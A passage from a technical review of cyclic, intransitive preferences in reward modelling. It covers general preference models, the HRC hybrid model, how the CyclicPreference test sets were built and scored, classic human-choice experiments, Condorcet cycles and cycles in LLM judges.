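However, these vectors have length 1 only where r is zero, so a GPM with one plane and vectors of fixed length can only approximate the Bradley–Terry model. With a second plane, and so four numbers per response, a GPM can reproduce any Bradley–Terry model whose rewards stay within a fixed range. Scaling down r and the constant c makes (r, c) fit inside the unit circle. Each response then gets the vector (r, c, z, 0), with z chosen to bring the length to 1. The second plane contributes z(A) × 0 − 0 × z(B) = 0, and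 the weight λ₁ can undo the scaling.

### How many dimensions does a GPM need?

Zhang and colleagues prove that the GPM can represent any set of pairwise preferences if the vectors are long enough. Vectors of 2n numbers can exactly reproduce any table of scores among n responses in which the score for B over A is the negative of the score for A over B.

The proof stores the table in the vectors. The first n numbers for a response are a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and the other n are half of its scores against each response. Comparing two responses takes half of the score from each vector. A second theorem needs only n numbers if n is even. For odd n, n − 1 are enough, because the rank of a skew-symmetric table is always even. Two numbers per response can therefore reproduce any table for three responses, and four can reproduce any table for four.

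So the length the theorem guarantees grows with the number of responses. The theorem doesn't show that a GPM of fixed size can represent every pattern, or that training will produce the right vectors.

A model may need fewer dimensions if it only has to predict the winner of each pair and not the exact probability. In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) worked out which patterns of wins and losses fit into two dimensions. A pattern fits exactly when, for every response, there is no cycle among the responses it beats and none among the responses that beat it. The smallest patterns that don't fit have four responses, three in a cycle and a fourth that either beats all three or loses to all three.

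### A cycle below a clear winner

In the first table of this reference, D beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. Arrows on a circle can't represent this pattern. If D beats all three, their arrows must all lie in the half-turn that follows D's. Within that half-turn, the arrow nearest to D's beats the other two and the next beats the last, so the three can't form a cycle. Changing the lengths of the arrows doesn't help, because the winner depends only on the angles.

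*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* makes this argument and proposes a remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which its developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. HRC gives each response both a single reward and a GPM vector, and adds the two results:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + ⟨Rv(A), v(B)⟩.

For the four responses, keep the vectors for A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° and give all three a reward of zero. The cycle stays as it was. D can have any vector of length 1, say the same one as A, and a reward of 2. It then beats A by 2, B by 2.87 and C by 1.13. Any reward above 1 would do, because the cyclic part can never cost D more than one point. (In the trained model the rewards can't leave a fixed range, so D's lead has to fit within it and still exceed whatever the scale gate makes of the cyclic part.)

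A GPM can do the same with a second plane. The proof in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* includes a construction that places the cycle's members around a circle in the first plane and gives them all the same arrow in the second. D's arrow has zero length in the first plane and points 90° clockwise from the shared arrow in the second. So the members' comparisons with one another depend only on the first plane, where they form a cycle, and D beats each of them by the same margin in the second. Rescaling every vector to length 1 shrinks the scores but doesn't change any winner.

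The second four-response example, in which every response loses at least once, does fit into two dimensions, with A at 0°, B at 60°, C at 120° and D at 200°. The Bradley–Terry model has the same ceiling in both examples, but the models with vectors differ:

| Model | Numbers per response | Ceiling when D beats a cycle | Ceiling when every response loses once or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
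| GPM, one plane | 2 | 83.3% | 100% |
| HRC, one plane | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| GPM, two planes | 4 | 100% | 100% |

When one response, D, beats every member of a cycle, a GPM with one plane is no more accurate than a single score. It can get the whole cycle right only if it wrongly predicts that D loses to one of the cycle's members. This is arguably a worse mistake than an error within the cycle, because a developer who wants the best response would no longer find that D beats all the others.

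### Can any fixed number of dimensions be enough?

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also makes the stronger claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which no choice of vectors can represent both the cycle and a response that beats all its members. If this is true, adding planes to a GPM would never fully solve the problem, and a separate reward would be necessary.

The proof doesn't establish the claim for all possible vectors. It spaces the members of the cycle evenly around a circle and gives each of them the same arrow in every plane. Whatever vector D has, its scores against the members then rise and fall like a sine wave around the circle, so D must lose to some of them if there are enough. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that D can't beat every member when their vectors are fixed in this arrangement. Training can change the members' vectors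 as well as D's.

The construction with two planes moves them, and it works for a cycle of any length. Four numbers per response are therefore enough to represent any cycle (A₁ beats A₂, A₂ beats A₃, and so on until the last member beats A₁) and a response above it. The first half of the theorem contradicts the second.

No fixed number of dimensions is enough to represent every possible pattern of preferences. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that the number needed to cover all patterns among n responses grows at least in proportion to the square root of n. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a cycle through all ten fixes the winner of only ten of those pairs. If the labels fix all 45, the pattern can be much harder to represent.

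This limit also applies to HRC, because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out, HRC is equivalent to a GPM in which two coordinates have the form (r, c), with c constant. A GPM that can represent some pattern can use one more plane to add a response that beats everything in the pattern. HRC can do the same with one more learned number, so it needs slightly fewer learned numbers than the GPM.

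A better case for HRC is that it may be easier to train. On synthetic data with a cycle and a dominant response, HRC identified the dominant response sooner than a GPM with two planes and ended with higher accuracy. That GPM can represent the pattern perfectly, so the difference must come from training.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a remainder

The theoretical argument for HRC depends on a decomposition from game theory. Any table of pairwise scores splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each entry is the difference between two responses' individual scores. In the cyclic part, every response's scores average zero. A response's individual score can be computed as its average pairwise score against all the responses, counting zero against itself.

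Suppose every win in the first four-response example counts +1 and every loss −1. D's average is then 3/4, and A, B and C each average −1/4. The transitive part therefore puts D one point above A, B and C, which are level with one another. Subtracting it from the table gives zero for all of D's comparisons and leaves the cycle among A, B and C unchanged. Here the split separates the clear winner from the cycle, as HRC's designers intend.

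Preferences can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. Singh and Davidov give a small example in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. They add a ranking of three items to a cycle among the same items, and the result remains transitive as long as the ranking's weight is more than half the cycle's weight.

The cyclic part of a model can be useful even for preferences without a cycle, because it lets the model fit the probabilities better. In an earlier example, annotators chose A over B, B over C and A over C 70% of the time each, which is transitive but doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Each preference is 0.85 in log odds. The transitive part is 0.56 for A over B, 0.56 for B over C and 1.13 for A over C. The cyclic part adds 0.28 to each of the first two and subtracts 0.28 from the third.

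### The zero-mean condition

HRC's two terms match the two parts of the decomposition only if the GPM term averages zero for every response, which holds if the vectors themselves average zero. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* justifies this condition by assuming that the vectors, which all have length 1, are spread evenly in every direction.

The trained vectors did not balance out. In an HRC model with one plane, built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, where 0 means the vectors balance out and 1 means they all point the same way. Before any scaling, a response whose vector is at right angles to this average gains or loses an average of 0.53 points across opponents, and the most it could gain against a single opponent is one point. The term that should contain only cycles therefore also ranks responses. The paper acknowledges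 that this term may capture some transitive signal, but reports that HRC still does better than the GPM on benchmarks.

This doesn't affect the predictions, because the sum of the two terms is the same however it is split. The split can be corrected after training. If a response has vector v and the average vector is m, adding ⟨Rv, m⟩ to each response's reward and subtracting m from its vector leaves every pairwise score unchanged and makes the new vectors average zero. The average has to be taken separately for each prompt, because the model only compares responses to the same prompt, and large averages for individual prompts could cancel out over a whole data set. The correction matters for anyone who uses the terms separately, as HRC's developers do when they train a chatbot with more weight on the reward at first and more on the cyclic term later.

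## How are cyclic test sets built, and what do models score on them?

A GPM can represent a cycle, but training may not find the right vectors. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback and compared a GPM with a Bradley–Terry reward model on them. The HRC paper, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, later used the same method but added a response that beats every member of the cycle.

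### Constructing the cycles

Zhang and colleagues call their data CyclicPreference and describe four steps:

1. Keep the UltraFeedback prompts that have at least three responses with ratings on the separate criteria.
2. Take three responses to a prompt and check whether their ratings form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair.
3. Label each pair according to the criterion that decides it.
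4. Collect the resulting triples, or longer cycles, into data sets.

The first step should remove very little, because UltraFeedback has four rated responses for every prompt. The criterion is not used after the third step, so the model receives only the prompt, the two responses and the winner.

Each of the four data sets leaves out one of UltraFeedback's four criteria and contains between 216 and 363 instances. This is surprisingly few, since UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts give about 256,000 triples, and random ratings would produce a cycle in a sixth to a quarter of them. Ties and agreement between criteria lower that rate, but the four steps don't explain a drop to about one triple in 700. Perhaps the search covered only part of UltraFeedback.

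GPT-4 rated the responses in these sets one criterion at a time, and the researchers used a rule to turn those ratings into labels. No person compared the pairs, although the paper describes accuracy on these sets as the share of "human-provided preferences" that a model predicts correctly.

### A cycle from real ratings

The paper prints two examples from UltraFeedback in full. In the first, the prompt asks for the history and significance of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. Response A confuses the centre with several other institutions. B is confident but gets the founding year and the location wrong. C describes a different institution, the Mississippi Museum of Art. These are their ratings, with the averages added:

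| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| **C** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on instruction following, so the labels form a cycle. Yet C has the best average by a wide margin. It beats B on three of the four criteria, and it beats A on two and ties on one. The cycle depends on B's 5 for truthfulness, the only criterion on which B beats C. That rating is doubtful, because the comment printed next to it says the response contains factual errors.

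The same three criteria also produce the reverse cycle, in which B beats A on truthfulness, A beats C on honesty, and C beats B on instruction following. The second example, about a school cooking competition, can be reversed in the same way. None of the four steps determines which of the two cycles becomes the label.

Zhang and colleagues use the examples to support a stronger claim, that preferences can be cyclic even when the criteria stay the same. But their explanation of the first example uses a different criterion for each pair. They say that A beats B because A is more accurate, that some evaluators prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is thorough. These two groups of evaluators may be different people, and the paper reports no votes from either. The claim that A is more accurate than B also conflicts with the printed ratings,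 where B scores higher than A for truthfulness.

### The scores and the ceiling

Both models in the comparison start from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with about two billion parameters.

| Criterion left out | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.4% | 100% |
| Honesty | 61.6% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Helpfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The GPM leads by 37 to 50 points. But single scores can match at most two of the three labels in a cycle, so 33.3 points of each gap were certain before anyone trained a model. On three of the four sets, the Bradley–Terry model fell only four or five points short of its ceiling of 66.7%. (If a set also contains cycles of four responses, with labels only between neighbours, the ceiling for those is 75%.)

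The comparison with random guessing fits only the set without truthfulness, though the paper's abstract applies it to any Bradley–Terry model. If the test covers whole cycles of three responses, any ranking of the responses in a cycle matches either one or two of the three labels. In that case, an accuracy of 62.4% means that the model got two labels right in about 87% of the cycles and one in the rest. The corresponding figures for the sets without honesty and without helpfulness are 85% and 89%. A random ranking would get two labels right in only half of the cycles.

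These results are too good to be chance, which is odd because the labels in a complete cycle don't favor any response over the others. The training data may have contained only two of the three labels for many cycles. A reward model can satisfy both, which gives it two out of three right on the whole cycle. Alternatively, the models may have trained on one comparison at a time, so the last few updates may have shifted the scores towards the most recent labels. Which explanation is right depends on how the researchers divided the comparisons between training and testing.

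### Did the models see the test data in training?

Zhang and colleagues say they tested on the training data set but with different comparison pairs. The models had therefore already seen the test prompts, and probably most of the responses. It is unclear from this description how the pairs differed.

The Bradley–Terry reward model's 62% accuracy suggests that they did not train on two labels from each cycle and test on the third. A reward model that has learned A over B and B over C must put A above C, so it would get C over A wrong, and its accuracy on the withheld labels would be close to zero.

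A GPM would have no good way to predict the third label from the first two either, because A over B and B over C fit an ordinary ranking as well as a cycle. In a GPM with one plane, these two labels get the highest probability when B's arrow is a quarter-turn from A's and C's is a quarter-turn from B's. A and C then point in opposite directions, which gives a score of zero and a probability of 50%. To reach 100%, the GPM would need to have learned from other prompts that the third label always closes a cycle.

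The test pairs could instead come from other triples of the same prompts. Each prompt has four responses, so any two triples share two of them, and the model would already have seen most of the material in training. Or the test pairs could be the training pairs with the two responses swapped. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of a GPM's score, so this would not test a GPM.

The README of general-preference, the GPM's code repository, lists training code for both kinds of model, an evaluation on the benchmark RewardBench, and a script for evaluating a "custom-defined dataset", but its description of that script doesn't include instructions for dividing the cyclic data.

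The largest set has 363 instances, but none of the four Bradley–Terry accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 363. For instance, 226 correct answers would give 62.3% and 227 would give 62.5%, so 62.4% is impossible. The accuracies therefore can't come from scoring that set once as 363 single comparisons. Each instance may be a triple with three comparisons, the test may have used a different selection of pairs, or the figures may be averages over several runs.

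### What memorisation could explain

The training settings for the cyclic sets make memorisation likely. Zhang and colleagues trained their main models on 80,000 comparisons for two passes in batches of 32, or about 5,000 updates. On the cyclic sets, they trained for 50 passes with a batch size of one. If each instance is one training example, that is between 10,800 and 18,150 updates on a few hundred examples.

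The GPM can memorise a cycle just by associating each of the three responses with a direction on the circle, without detecting anything about honesty or helpfulness. Two numbers per response can represent any pattern of wins among three responses, so a GPM could also memorise labels chosen by coin toss.

The GPM's 100% score still shows that ordinary training can find vectors that fit a cycle, which the theorems about the GPM do not establish. The paper also plots learned vectors for cycles of three, four and five items. The Bradley–Terry model could not fit the cycles, even with the same opportunity to memorise them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what the two models can represent, but much weaker evidence that a GPM can predict cyclic preferences between responses outside its training data.

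The perfect scores make predicting labels for new responses look easier than it is. Suppose a GPM predicts a cycle for every triple of new responses. It gets all three labels right if it chooses the right direction and all three wrong otherwise, so its accuracy equals the share of directions it gets right. If it guesses, it averages 50%, the same as a reward model with random scores. To beat the Bradley–Terry ceiling, it has to get the direction right in more than two thirds of the cycles.

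For triples like the two printed examples, the ratings support a cycle in either direction. A model could still do well on new prompts if the researchers chose the direction by a consistent rule, such as always taking the first cycle found when going through the criteria in a fixed order. The model would then have learned a pattern in how the researchers built the labels, which may have nothing to do with how anyone chooses between answers.

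### Which comparisons are missing?

The most important test would use new prompts, with all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the train/test split. It would show directly how much of the 100% score remains when the model can't rely on memory.

In a second experiment, researchers could reverse every label and train another GPM. The reversed labels would still form cycles, and for triples like the printed examples they would fit the ratings equally well. If the GPM reached 100% on the training pairs both times, that score would not show whether the original labels reflect real preferences. On new prompts, the comparison would be informative only if the researchers reversed the labels for a random half of the prompts. Reversing all of them is a consistent change, so a model that can learn the original labels can also learn the reversed ones.

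The paper also reports no results on these sets for a pair model such as PairRM, which can represent cycles too. If such a model also scored 100%, the GPM's advantage over the Bradley–Terry model would not be specific to vectors. A GPM would still use less compute because it needs fewer runs, but it would be no more accurate on these sets.

A reward model that takes the criterion as input would be a stronger competitor than the Bradley–Terry model, because it can fit all three labels of a constructed cycle. Pitis and colleagues trained such a model successfully, but on data without cycles of three. If one also did well on CyclicPreference, the Bradley–Terry model's errors would come from discarding the criterion, and a developer who has the separate ratings could avoid those errors by keeping the ratings.

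The test sets contain only cycles, so a model isn't penalized for predicting a cycle for every triple. In practice that would be a serious fault, because many prompts would then have no best response. A fairer test would also include triples that the same criteria put in a consistent order, and count how often the model predicts a cycle for them.

### A cycle with a dominant response

The test set built for HRC mixes a ranking with a cycle. Each prompt has four responses, selected using three of UltraFeedback's four criteria. Three of the responses form a cycle when a different criterion decides each pair. The fourth, D, beats the other three on all the chosen criteria. This gives six labels per prompt, three within the cycle and three wins for D.

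D's wins don't depend on how the three criteria are combined, since any positive weights give the same result, though the criterion left out could still favour another response. The labels within the cycle depend on which criterion decides each pair, as they do in CyclicPreference.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that models learned these labels in two stages. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 75% as they identified D, then to 100% as they learned the cycle. A model that has found D but can't yet order the other three would average 4.5 correct labels out of six, which matches the plateau at 75%.

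A plausible reason D comes first is that the vectors for the four responses are probably similar at the start of training. D's three wins all push its vector in the same direction. A's win over B pushes A's vector one way, but its loss to C pushes it almost exactly the opposite way, and the same happens to B and C. The labels in the cycle therefore have little effect until these three vectors begin to separate.

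The experiment compared these models:

| Model | Numbers per response | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPM, one plane | 2 | fails to learn the cycle |
| GPM, two planes | 4 | slower first stage and lower final accuracy than HRC |
| HRC, one plane | 3 | faster first stage and higher final accuracy |
| HRC, two planes | 5 | faster first stage and higher final accuracy |

The one-plane GPM's failure was predictable, because the model can't represent a cycle together with a response, here D, that beats every response in the cycle. It can represent the cycle without D, although the paper describes the result as a failure to capture cyclic structure.

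The paper doesn't give the final accuracies, so the size of HRC's advantage over the GPM with two planes is unknown. It reports that accuracy reached 100% in the second stage, but not which models reached it. It also doesn't give the number of prompts in the data set.

The account of this experiment includes no Bradley–Terry baseline. The first stage is a pure ranking task, which a Bradley–Terry model can also learn. HRC contains such a model as its reward term, so it should find D quickly. A baseline would show whether HRC learns the ranking faster than a plain reward model, and how many of the six labels require a vector.

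The account also doesn't describe a split between training and test prompts. A split matters because the two stages may not carry over equally well to new prompts. UltraFeedback's responses come from models as different as GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B, and a response that wins on three criteria at once is probably just a better answer. A model could learn to recognise such answers in general but only memorise the direction of each cycle. Its accuracy would then reach 100% on the training prompts but stay near 75% on new ones.

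## How often do cycles occur in preferences that nobody constructed?

The cycles in CyclicPreference and in HRC's test set exist because researchers chose a criterion for each pair. Measuring how often cycles occur without such a rule requires someone to compare A with B, B with C and C with A, and decide each time which is better overall. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1950s, asking people to compare marriage partners or gambles instead of chatbot responses. Most of the work on groups of people is theoretical. Researchers have measured cycles directly in LLM judges, but some of the cycles they found may be noise.

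### Marriage partners with conflicting strengths

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May had 62 college students choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| **Y** | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
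| **Z** | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Each partner ranks first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third, like the three responses rated for honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness in the earlier example. Students who choose whichever partner is better on most criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Seventeen students (27%) made these choices. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, and nobody produced the reverse cycle.

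The students weren't choosing blindly, because coin tosses would have produced about as many cycles but split them about equally between the two directions. Chance could still explain the cycles if some choices were more likely than others. Thirty-nine students chose X over Y, 57 chose Y over Z and 33 chose Z over X. If all 62 had chosen randomly in those proportions, with each choice independent of the others, about 19 would have produced this cycle and about one the reverse, which is close to what May found. He asked about each pair only once, so we can't tell from his data whether the 17 would have made the same choices again.

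May also designed the partners so that their strengths conflicted. The students made the judgements themselves, but the 27% figure is not an estimate of how often cycles occur in preferences among ordinary options.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's 1969 experiments addressed the lack of repetition by giving participants the same choices several times. The best known used five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Participants saw the chance as a shaded part of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay.

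Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will choose the bigger prize from any two neighbouring gambles. The difference in chance is obvious between the two extreme gambles, so the same person may choose the one with the better chance, which would complete a cycle through all five gambles. The employer who picks the more intelligent applicant unless the test scores are close follows the same rule.

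Tversky first tested 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices suggested that they might be intransitive. Those eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of them showed the predicted pattern, preferring the bigger prize when the two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better chance of winning when the gambles were at opposite ends. Because Tversky selected both the gambles and the people, the experiment can show at most that such cycles exist, not how common they are.

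### Could changing rankings explain the choices?

Tversky counted people as intransitive if they chose A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time in each case. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object that a person can do this while holding a consistent ranking at every moment, if the ranking changes between choices. Someone who is equally likely to have A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B in mind will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

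They propose a stricter test. Any ranking without ties agrees with one or two of the three labels in a cycle. So if a person's choices come from a mixture of such rankings, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to between 100% and 200%. For three options, any probabilities whose sum is in that range can come from some mixture.

When choices vary, "transitive" can therefore mean several things, and the meanings don't always agree:

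| A over B | B over C | C over A | Do single scores fit exactly? | Do the majority choices form a ranking? | Could changing rankings explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 20% | yes | yes | yes |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | no | yes | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | no | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | no | yes | no |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | no | no | no |

"Single scores" here means the Bradley–Terry model. The third row is intransitive under Tversky's test, but Regenwetter and colleagues would not count it as intransitive, because the probabilities add up to only 180%. The fourth row is transitive under Tversky's test, because the majority choices give the order A, B, C. Regenwetter and colleagues would count it as intransitive, because the probabilities add up to 220% and no mixture of rankings can produce these choices.

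In May's experiment, the three shares add up to 208%, which exceeds the limit of 200% by less than one standard error. His totals could therefore have come from students whose rankings changed from one question to the next.

The data that Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined are consistent with transitive preferences, but their test is easy to pass. With 20 choices per pair, a person would have to choose in the direction of a three-way cycle about 78% of the time on each pair before the three percentages added up to clearly more than the 200% limit. A person with a stable but mild cyclic preference would therefore pass as transitive. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for cyclic preferences in individuals is weak, but it doesn't rule them out. Singh and Davidov mention the debate over how common violations are, but describe intransitivity as a recurring finding.

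For fitting a reward model, the dispute makes no difference, because single scores can't fit a cycle whatever its cause.

### Cycles in majority votes

A group can produce a cycle even if each member has one fixed ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox, as in the earlier example of three simulated users who each care about one criterion.

May's students also formed a cyclic majority: they preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. But this is not a clean example of the paradox, because the cycle disappears without the 17 students whose own choices were cyclic. Of the remaining 45, 23 prefer Y to X, 40 prefer Y to Z and 29 prefer X to Z, so the majority ranking is Y, X, Z.

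Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how likely cyclic majorities are when several labelers judge a language model's responses. They prove that, without ties, a reward model can match the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

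Their probabilities come from assumptions about the labelers, not from measured votes:

- Every labeler has a strict ranking of all n responses, so there are no ties and no individual cycles.
- The labelers draw their rankings independently.
- Either all rankings are equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, or the rankings follow the Luce model, in which better responses have a higher chance of a high rank.

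With at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 100% as n grows.

Under impartial culture with three labelers, a given triple of responses is cyclic in 12 of 216 cases, or one in 18, as in the earlier count for a majority of three criteria. Thirty responses contain ten triples that don't overlap, and these are independent. The probability that none is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%, so there is a cycle at least 44% of the time. With 100 responses, there is one at least 85% of the time.

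For three responses, Liu and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle is about 6%. This is close to one in 18 but rests on a different assumption, that every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings is equally likely.

A Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of alternatives, n, grows. With three labelers and impartial culture, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

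### Do the theorems rule out reward models?

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will very probably fail to capture human preferences. But this doesn't follow for the population under the Luce model. In that model every response has a positive weight λ. A labeler picks a top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next one from the rest in the same way, and so on. It follows that a random labeler prefers A to B with probability

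λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log λ. A reward model can therefore describe the population exactly. The cycles appear because only a few labelers vote and their majorities differ from the population's by chance.

Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. In the population, 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. A panel of three labelers will still produce a cyclic majority about 2.5% of the time. That rate approaches zero as the panel grows. The theorem instead keeps the panel fixed and adds responses, which creates more triples with nearly equal weights.

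Impartial culture is the case where all weights are equal. The population is then split 50–50 on every pair, so chance decides each vote.

Asking more labelers does not remove the cycle in a Condorcet paradox with three equal camps. Only data can show whether people disagree about chatbot responses in that way. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cycles in real-world data, but it predates today's chatbots.

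### What is known about people comparing chatbot responses?

There is little evidence on this, because few data sets include separate pairwise human judgments of three or more responses to the same prompt. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons, and very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. His best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets, but HelpSteer2-Preference has only two responses per prompt. InstructGPT's labelers ranked the responses, which rules out cycles. Arena's votes can show cycles among chatbots, but not among several answers to one prompt.

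It is possible, though, to estimate how many cycles ordinary disagreement would produce. Suppose three responses have a correct order, A, B, C, and a labeler gets each pair right with probability q. A cycle arises if only the comparison of A with C is wrong, or if only that comparison is right. The probability is

q²(1 − q) + (1 − q)²q = q(1 − q).

Two labelers disagree on a pair with probability 2q(1 − q), so the share of cyclic triples is half the rate of disagreement. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed 27.4% of the time. If such labelers had compared each pair once, separately from the others, about 13.7% of triples would have been cyclic even if nobody's preferences were.

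The real figure would probably be somewhat lower. Labelers should make fewer mistakes comparing A with C than comparing neighbouring responses, and some disagreement between labelers reflects lasting differences in taste, which don't make one person's labels cyclic. Still, finding cycles in 10% of human-labeled triples would not by itself be evidence of cyclic preferences.

### How many cycles do coin flips produce?

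Random labels make a quarter of all triples cyclic. Eight responses form 56 triples, so coin flips give an average of 14 cyclic triples per prompt. Other common measures rise much faster with the number of responses:

| Responses | Average cyclic triples | Prompts with at least one cycle | Prompts without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 of 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 62.5% | 50% |
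| 5 | 2.5 of 10 | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 8 | 14 of 56 | over 99.9% | 93.8% |

The share of prompts with at least one cycle is a poor measure of how cyclic a judge is. If 5% of triples are cyclic, a prompt with eight responses has 2.8 cyclic triples on average, and most prompts could contain a cycle. The share depends on the number of responses per prompt, so studies that use different numbers can't be compared on it.

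Cyclic triples are easy to count from the number of wins each response has. A triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all responses gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the rest are cyclic. In the four-response example where D beats three responses that form a cycle, D has three wins and the others have one each, so three of the four triples have no cycle and one is cyclic.

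Singh and Davidov trace statistical work on the problem back to Kendall and Smith, who introduced a coefficient of consistency in 1940. It compares the number of cyclic triples with the largest number possible, and ranges from 1 when there are none to 0 when there are as many as possible. For eight responses, the largest possible number is 20, and preferences chosen by coin flip score 0.3 on average.

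If coin flips decided every comparison among eight responses to one prompt, the number of three-way cycles would average 14, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a count of 11 or 17 would be unremarkable. Over 100 prompts, the average is precise enough to distinguish a judge's choices from coin flips. But an average well below 14 shows only that the judge isn't choosing at random. The remaining cycles could be noise, or a few could be stable preferences.

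### LLM judges with a checklist

LLM judges make it practical to compare every pair, and their preferences do contain cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found cycles on the AlpacaEval benchmark. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) also measured them and presented a training method called PROSPER.

The researchers took 100 prompts from WildChecklists, a set of real user requests for which a language model had written checklists. The chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote N responses to each prompt. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared them in pairs and scored each comparison from 0 to 4, where 4 means the first response is much better and 2 means there is no major difference. They averaged five scores to reduce noise, and averaged over both orders of the responses to offset any bias towards the first or second position.

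The judge scored each pair either on the whole checklist at once (the joint version) or on one item at a time (the single-item version). For each version, the researchers measured the share of prompts with a cycle of any length and the share with no Condorcet winner.

Both versions often produced cycles when N was large enough. Splitting the checklist reduced both measures, but not to zero. The paper gives the rates only in a chart.

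The reduction applies to the average item, because the researchers computed both measures for every combination of prompt and item in the single-item version before averaging. If each prompt had five items, and each item had a cycle 20% of the time, independently of the others, 67% of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item. So the joint version could have more cycles than the average item but fewer than the checklist as a whole.

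Some of the cycles that remain in the single-item version may still come from several criteria. The judge was told to consider whether each response satisfied the request, stayed on topic and had the right tone, and then to focus on the item in question. With only one criterion, it would have had nothing to switch to, and one might expect no cycles.

### Would the same cycles appear again?

Averaging five scores doesn't remove all the noise. If three responses are equally good, the average score for each pair will still slightly favor one response by chance, and a quarter of such triples will be cyclic no matter how many times the judge repeats the comparisons. Near-ties are likely in this experiment because the same chatbot wrote all the responses to each prompt.

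A better check is to run the judge twice and look for the same cycles. If coin flips make a triple cyclic on the first run, the second run has only a one-in-eight chance of giving the same three labels. If the judge prefers each winner 95% of the time, the same cycle returns 86% of the time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues already had several scores for every pair, so anyone with those scores could split them in half and make this check without running the judge again. Their paper doesn't report this check, so it is unclear how many of the cycles are stable.

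A stable cycle might arise because the judge weighs large and small gaps differently, as in Tversky's additive-difference model, or because it uses different criteria for different pairs. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary the responses on known criteria and see how the labels change.

### Estimating the cyclic part

Counting cyclic triples gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. A statistical model can use the repeated comparisons to estimate how strong the cycles are and how uncertain that estimate is. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) propose such a model for win–loss data in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*.

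The model starts from the number of times A beats B in repeated comparisons. It writes the log odds of A beating B as a sum:

log odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + c(A, B) + x(A, B)·β.

The first two terms give the difference between the two responses' single scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. c(A, B) is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for each response, as in the decomposition behind HRC. The last term contains known facts about the pair, such as a difference in length, and β measures their effect.

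Eight responses form 28 pairs. Ignoring the known facts, seven numbers describe the ranking and 21 describe the cyclic part, so the model could fit any 28 log odds perfectly, including those from coin flips. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most of the cyclic part is close to zero but a few components may be large. It shrinks weak cyclic effects towards zero unless the data support them, and leaves strong ones almost unchanged.

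The output is a range of plausible values for each part, along with the probability that the preferences meet each of three standards. Suppose A beats B and B beats C at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
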